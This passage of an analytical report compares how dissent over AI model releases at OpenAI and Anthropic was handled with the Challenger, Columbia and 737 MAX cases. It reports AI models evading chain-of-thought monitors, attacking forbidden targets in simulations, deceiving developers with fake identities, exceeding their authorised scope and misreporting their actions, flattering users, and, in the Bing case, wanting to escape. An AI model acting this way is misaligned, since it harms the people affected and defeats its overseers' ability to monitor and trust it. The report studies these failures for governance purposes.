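EU law protects more people, including contractors, former employees and job applicants, and the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act. EU law also protects some disclosures to the press or civil society groups. According to OpenAI's summary of the rules for its staff, a person may go public if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, if the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. SB 53 does not list journalists or outside safety researchers among the recipients of protected reports.

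### What staff said in 2026

Axios' *AI+* (2026) described a wave of warnings and resignations at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in February. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there and stayed, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Hubinger put the risk above 10% within a decade.

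A third researcher, Samuel Marks, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Fortune, 2026). In October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and called for safeguards like those in the nuclear industry. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026).

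These statements are about the direction of AI development more than any particular release. A regulator could do little with them, because they do not identify a model, a test or a broken rule. They are still useful evidence that people who know the systems well and have chosen to stay share the worry.

People can also lose their jobs for speaking to outsiders. That autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

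The researchers gave their own account in a letter to the board's safety committee and two advisory groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Korbak, METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, tried to follow rules the company was still writing. Balesni believed that senior staff supported the contacts with outsiders. The IT department had failed to remove Wang's access to an executive's account, and Wang opened a sensitive email there by mistake and reported it within minutes.

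Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI's policy lists unapproved communication channels and unauthorised disclosure as misconduct, and companies have good reasons for such rules. But the researchers' jobs required close contact with outside experts, and they say that colleagues no longer know what is allowed. If employees cannot predict which conversations will get them fired, some will also avoid useful ones. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal.

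The most direct doubts about releases came on November 24. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

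OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither company said the employees were wrong. But the sources were anonymous, and the views of two dozen people don't show how many of their thousands of colleagues agree. It is also unclear whether any of them had objected to a particular release through an internal channel.

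### Challenger and the objection that stopped halfway

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The boosters' joints relied on rubber O-rings, which sealed more slowly in the cold. The engineers did not want to launch below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight, and the forecast was below freezing.

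NASA managers on the call challenged the advice, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his management hat. They reversed the advice while two of their engineers were still arguing against the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

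The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers found that the officials who gave final approval did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The NASA managers on the call had treated the matter as settled at their level. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

That night the engineers also had to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, one of them testified, whereas normally they had to show that a launch was safe.

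They could have made a stronger case with data they already had. On the call they discussed two flights with O-ring damage, one in cold weather and one in warm, so temperature did not seem decisive. The commission looked at all the flights, including those without damage. O-rings had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

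C(7, 4) / C(24, 4) = 35 / 10,626,

or about 0.3%. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis. A channel for dissent is more useful if objectors also get the time and data to test their case.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that over several years both they and the engineers had come to see O-ring damage as normal because no disaster had followed.

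### How NASA changed who can object

NASA set up a new safety office after Challenger, but in 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, as before the Challenger accident, engineers who were worried about damage to the wing had to prove that the situation was unsafe. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements, approve every exception to them, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

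NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, whose funding does not come through the programmes they check. A programme manager who wants to accept a residual safety risk needs their formal agreement. If the risk is to human life, the people who will bear it, or their representatives, must also consent. An employee who disagrees with a decision can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

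Controllers also take a poll before a launch, and "one 'no-go' holds it", according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. NASA used such polls in 1986, but the Thiokol engineers who objected had no vote in the final one.

Top officials can overrule a "no" from an earlier review. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. They recorded their objection but did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely. Griffin could have been wrong, but he had heard the objection and took responsibility for the decision, which nobody at the top had done for Challenger.

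### The 737 MAX and tests by the manufacturer

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf.

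Delegation gave the FAA access to expertise it lacked, but it also meant that the employees answered to both the FAA and Boeing. In its 2020 report, the House transportation committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of these employees who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. It found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

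Information also went missing for more ordinary reasons. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents.

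The FAA also had a warning after the first crash, when it estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months after that estimate.

Congress changed the system in 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties.

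### How far the comparison holds for AI

Schedule pressure is the clearest similarity. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, NASA had a crowded launch calendar, and OpenAI's executives cited release dates when they answered the two employees. Information also gets lost in similar ways. OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about the agents' message board in July, much as the FAA's engineers did not know about the stronger MCAS.

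OpenAI and Anthropic have moved the burden of proof in opposite directions. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff pause the activity unless they can quickly show that the alert is false, so the burden is on those who want to continue. Anthropic used to automatically treat a model as dangerous if staff could not show that it was below a threshold. It no longer does, so an employee who objects to such a model now has to persuade the approvers that the risk is too high.

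In one respect, AI developers have less outside checking than Boeing did. Boeing's employees were applying the FAA's standards, and the FAA could take the work back. When an American AI company tests its own model, it usually isn't doing so on a regulator's behalf and doesn't need a regulator to accept the result.

The comparison is weaker on technical standards. Thiokol's engineers could point to a temperature outside NASA's experience, and aircraft designers must keep the expected rate of catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours. AI has few limits as definite as these. NASA's technical authorities control requirements and exceptions to them, but a similar office at an AI company would often have only its own judgement to set against the chief executive's. It could start with the company's existing rules, for instance by controlling the capability thresholds and approving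 any departure from the planned tests.

It is also unclear whether AI executives lack information in the way NASA's did. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Marks said the opposite is true at Anthropic, where senior people worry most, although some of Mills's sources think executives have lost touch with the danger. If Marks is right, better channels for warnings would help less than they would have at NASA, because the executives already share the concern and go ahead for other reasons.

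Spaceflight and AI testing also differ in whether those at risk can consent. Astronauts can, but Hugging Face had no chance to refuse the risk that OpenAI's tests created.

Finally, an AI model reaches the public in stages rather than in a single launch. A company trains it, tests it, gives it to staff, releases it to some customers and then to everyone, and keeps updating it. One poll just before the public release would miss much of the danger, but a poll at every stage could delay many safe models. Suppose ten people vote at each of five stages, and each wrongly objects to a safe model 2% of the time, independently of the others. Objections would then hold up about 18% of safe models at any given stage, and about 64% at one or more stages. That might be tolerable if most holds lasted a day, as they often do in spaceflight, but not if each took several weeks to resolve. A company could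 limit the delays by letting a single objection block only irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, and by giving a named executive a short deadline to answer objections to other steps.

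## Releases that went ahead despite doubts

At least four times between 2022 and 2026, OpenAI or its partner Microsoft put a model into use despite a reason to wait. The evidence varies in quality. OpenAI has published accounts of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o and of GPT-6 Astra. Information about the GPT-4 test in India and the original GPT-4o launch comes mostly from journalists and court testimony.

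### GPT-4 in Bing in India

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot called itself Sydney in a conversation with a New York Times columnist and said it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had run into similar trouble months earlier, and Semafor also found that early testers had reported problems.

At least some people at both companies knew about the Indian test. According to a summary in Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, The New Yorker later reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. The summary adds that OpenAI's leadership did not know at the time, which is hard to reconcile with that advice unless it came from more junior staff. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it.

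Microsoft made the decision, reportedly without the approval it was supposed to get. The two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models. According to Microsoft, certain capability thresholds trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and the companies used this process for GPT-4. That is compatible with the press reports, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its general launch and still have been bypassed in India.

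Microsoft's explanation changed over time. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020, and that the lessons had helped with the new Bing. A spokesman, Frank Shaw, told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. Madhyamam reports that the company confirmed they had used GPT-4 after the New Yorker investigation appeared.

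Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the episode as "kind of completely ignored", but it damaged the directors' trust in Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, another director, later learned it had approved only one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian test among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Toner said on a podcast that Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation, and that the four directors who fired him concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune (2024)).

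In Musk's lawsuit, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had not been truthful with her about whether a new model needed the safety board's review (Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). The judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Live updates*), but those were about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict did not settle whether Murati was right.

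### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI staff objected to how little time they had to check GPT-4o for dangers. Testers squeezed their evaluations into one week before the launch in May 2024, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal. They expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated its new Preparedness Framework as an afterthought.

The safety team knew about the problem before the launch. Three people told the Post that team members felt pressure to speed up the tests to meet a date leadership had set. One of them said "we basically failed at the process", and OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before testing began (The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*). These sources were anonymous, but the short schedule is the best-supported part of the story because a representative of the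 preparedness team also acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and called it "not the best way to do it" (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*).

OpenAI's rule at the time was to release a model only if its risk was rated "Medium" or lower after safeguards. The rule didn't take into account how long testers had to reach that rating. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that testers have a 20% chance of finding in any given week. They would have an 80% chance of missing it after one week and about a 17% chance after eight (0.8⁸). The model could get the same rating after either period, but the eight-week rating would be based on much stronger evidence.

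OpenAI responded that the launch had been stressful for its safety team but that it had not cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. OpenAI also said more than 70 external experts had helped assess the model's risks. This is consistent with the Post's account, because the external experts could have started work before the team began its own tests for catastrophic risk.

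Days after the launch, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat" to products. In June, several current and former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to free workers from confidentiality agreements that stopped them from warning the public. The White House said only that it expected companies to keep their voluntary commitments on testing.

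The preparedness team's representative said OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". OpenAI's April 2025 framework put more emphasis on evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, with occasional deeper studies to check that the quicker tests work. This should mean fewer rushed weeks of testing, but for many releases the company relies on a quick test whose accuracy it last checked on an older model.

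### The update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The company's fuller review, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what its staff saw before the release. The model generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new one. But some of the experts who try out each model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The release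 process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of that process.

The people deciding on the release knew about the testers' unease and considered withholding the update, but launched it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI writes that "we" made this decision and doesn't identify anyone by name or job title. No existing rule prevented the launch. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception served mainly to track progress. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised nine days earlier, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, so it did not apply to flattery.

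The positive user trials were weaker evidence than they looked, because people tend to like being flattered. Suppose that 5% of updates are too sycophantic, and that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of those and 15% of the others. When the testers are uneasy, the chance that the update is too sycophantic is

0.05 × 0.60 / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 17%.

Now suppose that sycophantic updates do well in user trials 95% of the time and other updates 70% of the time. A good trial then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 17% to 22%. These figures are invented, but whenever users prefer sycophantic updates, their approval should make the company more worried about sycophancy in particular.

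A similar preference probably helped cause the problem. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for responses that score well on several measures. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. Because the model was trained partly on users' approval, the user trial was not an independent check.

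OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) agreed with OpenAI about the cause, and thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the human testers. OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. It also promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

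Previously, a tester's vague worry was weighed against good test results. Under the new policy, it can be enough to stop a launch, which makes sense for faults that nobody has yet learned to measure. However, the review does not specify how much unease is enough or who gives the explicit approval. If the same people decide, and testers have no right to insist, managers could still dismiss a particular worry as too slight. A slight worry could be addressed with little disruption by delaying the launch a week or two while volunteers use the model.

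### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it knew far more about the model's risks than it had known about GPT-4o's, and it published much of what it knew. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest tier, for cyber capability. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

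In one evaluation, experts supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to find a way to take over a version of a widely used web browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and on this point OpenAI rated its model as more dangerous than the outside results alone would have suggested.

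OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act or answer. The finding that most obviously counted against release was that Astra's reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The system card also reports that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when researchers told it to. If later models continue the trend, OpenAI expects to have "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors". OpenAI also reported the decline in its launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), which any customer could read.

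#### The case for release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, describes two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm. Criminals or hostile states might use it, or the model might take harmful actions nobody had asked for.

OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into helping with attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of such requests in one test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies attacked the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for vetted users. Selected organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

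OpenAI relied mainly on better alignment to deal with unauthorised actions, and used monitoring as a second layer. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, it gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting but off-limits target. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company concluded that results like these "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public", despite the decline in monitorability.

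Better behaviour can make up for weaker monitoring, but only if the measurements of behaviour don't depend on the same monitoring. In the replayed tasks they partly did, because OpenAI used a monitor that judged the models' reasoning to identify misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the true number was about 81 for both models (73/0.9 for Sol), and Astra was no better. Such a large drop in the share caught seems unlikely for blatant misbehaviour, since OpenAI's monitors did much better when they could also see what the model did. It is harder to rule out for subtler problems, such as a model deliberately doing poor work. The test with the forbidden target is stronger evidence about Astra's behaviour, because an attack on that target is visible whatever the model writes in its reasoning.

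Outside evaluators were more cautious. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, found that it often recognised that it was being tested, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute could not tell how much these results depended on Astra noticing that the environment was simulated. It also ran out of time for some planned tests of monitorability.

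#### Who accepted the remaining risk

In August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI's rules bar it from developing a Critical model before it specifies adequate safeguards. The partial pause complied with that rule if a model that might be Critical does not count as Critical, or if the new requirements were adequate. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until August 28.

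To release the model, OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The April 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold in the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* is much lower, at 50 deaths or $1 billion, so an attack could do enormous damage without counting as severe under the older definition. The 2025 framework also requires the argument for a Critical model's safeguards to hold up if researchers find that the model can undermine them, so the monitorability finding was directly relevant to the decision.

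The system card covers the decision in one sentence, which states that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination that these safeguards are sufficient". Altman or someone he designated therefore accepted the remaining risk. The sentence does not identify that person, mention any disagreement within the group, or describe what the board's safety committee did. Altman wrote publicly around that time that caution was warranted and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this" (TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*).

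Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to further emphasise the limits of its alignment tests, noting that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable. A more careful account before the launch would have better helped customers decide whether to give Astra access to their systems. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring for unauthorised actions to most outside use of Astra and now requires models of this class to pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely. It later cancelled a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

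### Where the doubts stopped

| Release | What happened to the doubt | Who decided | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | It reportedly never reached the joint safety board for a decision | Microsoft | Press reports; Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 |
| GPT-4o launch | Staff complained, and leadership kept the date | OpenAI's leadership | Press reports and a team representative's admission |
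| GPT-4o update | The deciders heard it and gave more weight to user trials | Unnamed people at OpenAI | OpenAI's review |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI published the finding and judged the safeguards sufficient | OpenAI's leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | OpenAI's system card |

None of the four cases clearly involved a report that nobody read. In India, the body responsible for reviewing the model did not get the chance, and the OpenAI director who heard about the test had no direct control over what Microsoft did with Bing. A technical lock might have helped where a better-written report would not, for instance if Microsoft had needed a code from the safety board to switch on a new model.

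Before the GPT-4o launch, the testers had too little time to produce some of the evaluation results, and the staff who knew this could not move the launch date. A minimum testing period, set before anyone chose a launch date, would have dealt with both problems, though it would also have delayed a model that the testers expected to pass.

The sycophantic update is the clearest case of other evidence outweighing a warning. The people who approved it had the authority to stop it and had heard the testers' concerns, but they trusted the wrong measure. Because the harm appeared within days and OpenAI could reverse the update, the company learned quickly and changed its rules. It may not get such clear feedback on Astra. If a model is good at avoiding detection, a few months without visible problems could mean that it is behaving well or that its monitors are missing problems.

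The people who decided to release Astra had several weeks to consider the finding and the authority to stop the release. Better internal reporting or a longer system card would probably not have changed the outcome. To stop the release, someone who thought it was wrong would have needed either a rule that made a loss of monitorability a reason to hold a model back, or the power to overrule OpenAI's leadership.

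## Releases that were delayed, narrowed or cancelled

AI companies have also held back models they had a commercial reason to release. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic added protections to one model and limited another to selected customers. OpenAI cancelled a launch a few weeks before it was due, and both companies postponed training.

### Claude Opus 4: stronger protections for an uncertain risk

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it used its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. Its policy at the time treated a threshold as crossed unless Anthropic could rule that out.

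In one of Anthropic's tests, people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Those who used Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 1.7 times as high. Anthropic applied the same rule to both models, and released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards and Opus 4 under stricter ones.

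The stricter safeguards included filters that blocked dangerous answers about these weapons as the model wrote them, and more than 100 security measures. One measure limited how fast data could leave the company's servers. At a limit of one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a terabyte of model weights, which would give staff time to notice. The filters used some computing power and sometimes refused legitimate questions about biology, but Anthropic could still sell the model to everyone.

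Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made such decisions under the company's policy. About a week before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so it no longer covered insiders with lasting access to the systems that hold the model's weights. Critics pointed out that this made the standard easier to meet just as the company first had to meet it.

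Opus 4 is the clearest example here of a rule written in advance affecting a release. But the safeguards were ready and the launch went ahead, so the case is weak evidence of what the company would have done if the rule had been harder to follow.

### Claude Mythos Preview: access for defenders first

Anthropic gave up more revenue in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

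Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic limited access mainly because a general release would have given attackers and defenders the tool on the same day. An attacker can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, but a defender has to write a fix, test it and get millions of people to install it.

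Anthropic said in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The two executives who approve deployments presumably agreed to it. The company deserves credit for acting on a finding its rules did not cover, but the same executives could have released the model without breaking the policy.

The condition for lifting the restriction was similarly informal. Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous hacking requests, and planned to try them first on a less capable model. It introduced Mythos 5 two months later, and the US government soon took over deciding who could use it.

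### GPT-6.1 Astra: a launch cancelled over the model's behaviour

On September 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The model was to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex.

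Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the reason was that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done during a task.

These two faults are worse together. If an agent exceeds its instructions, the user can undo the damage and tighten the permissions if the agent admits it, but may never find out if the agent hides it. Suppose an older model oversteps in 2% of tasks and conceals this in 10% of those cases, which makes two hidden violations per 1,000 tasks. If a newer model oversteps in 4% of tasks and conceals this in 20% of those cases, there are eight. People also have fewer chances to notice violations when they leave a model alone for longer.

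OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a near miss, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain explained this by comparing the model with its predecessor. Such a comparison stops standards from slipping between versions, but a company that required only this could keep releasing models with a fault that the first one already had.

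GPT-6 Astra, the baseline model, remained available but raised concerns of its own. On the day the cancellation became public, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In these simulations, it had invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, found the behaviour concerning even though the model often seemed to suspect it was in a simulation, because it was not certain and also attacked targets it had described as real.

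The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's promise to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, which it made after a 2025 update caused GPT-4o to flatter users. Jain explained the result, but her public role does not show whether her team could have stopped the launch if Sam Altman had wanted to go ahead.

OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the base model, the product of the first and usually longest stage of training. It said it would build future versions of GPT-6 on that model while working on the faults. Still, it gave up a launch on the eve of DevDay, its developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

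#### The objection to a voluntary decision

Outsiders mostly objected that OpenAI had made the decision itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but calls it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one to decide. He notes that it has failed to secure models internally and to tell others promptly about incidents. For example, OpenAI seemingly took weeks to inform officials after its agents got into Australian government medical data. He also expects competitors to be tempted to use any delay to get ahead.

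One reader replied that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. This is true in that no government proposal would force OpenAI to sell a model it considers unsafe. The disagreement matters when a company wants to release a model and somebody else thinks it should not. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra itself, so the case cannot show what would have happened in such a dispute.

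#### The September training pause and GPT-6.2 Astra

Separately from cancelling the launch, OpenAI halted training of its latest models in late September, as reports of AI agents going rogue accumulated. Halting training delays a stronger model's use by the company's own staff and agents, as well as by customers. It therefore matters more than cancelling a launch for incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which happened before any customer was involved.

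Jackson links OpenAI's pauses to similar safety concerns and treats the pauses as evidence that the company was serious about slowing down. The pauses were OpenAI's own decisions. The automatic halt in its 2025 framework depends on a model's abilities, and the framework gives executives more discretion over how to respond to findings that a model tends to overstep or deceive.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The most direct way to judge whether it meets the standard that GPT-6.1 failed is to compare all three models on the same two evaluations, for authorised scope and honest reporting. A better average across many alignment tests would not be enough, because a model's average could rise if it became much better at refusing dangerous requests but slightly worse at reporting its actions, one of the faults that led to the cancellation.

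Better results on the two evaluations would also need checking. OpenAI knew which tests the earlier model had failed, so it had an obvious reason to train the next one on similar tasks. That could fix the underlying tendency or teach the model to behave well only in situations that look like the tests. New tasks, preferably written by people who did not work on the model, would help show which had happened.

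### What Anthropic held back in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced several delays at once, and journalists described them differently. CyberScoop opened its report with a six-week delay to a model's public release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also referred to a release in its headline but went on to describe a delay in training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general releases, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) focused on training.

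Anthropic had held back both. Amodei's essay describes three separate decisions. The six weeks apply only to pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Why | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To secure the weights and improve alignment | Anthropic must be satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
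| General release of new frontier models | No fixed period | The filters against misuse were not good enough | The filters must reach the standard Anthropic thinks more capable models need |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No fixed period | The company was still testing it | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |

The release pause covered models that Anthropic had already trained or was preparing to launch. When the company delayed training, the model did not yet exist, so there were no test results for it. Amodei said no security incident or specific concern prompted the delay. Anthropic was therefore taking a precaution based on what it expected the model to be like, whereas OpenAI had responded to measured faults in a finished model.

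Amodei announced the decisions as Anthropic's chief executive and presented them as the company's own. Anthropic also judges whether the conditions are met. Amodei wrote that the company would extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves it to decide in January how much progress is enough. An outside evaluator could check progress more easily if Anthropic named, for example, the attacks its security must withstand.

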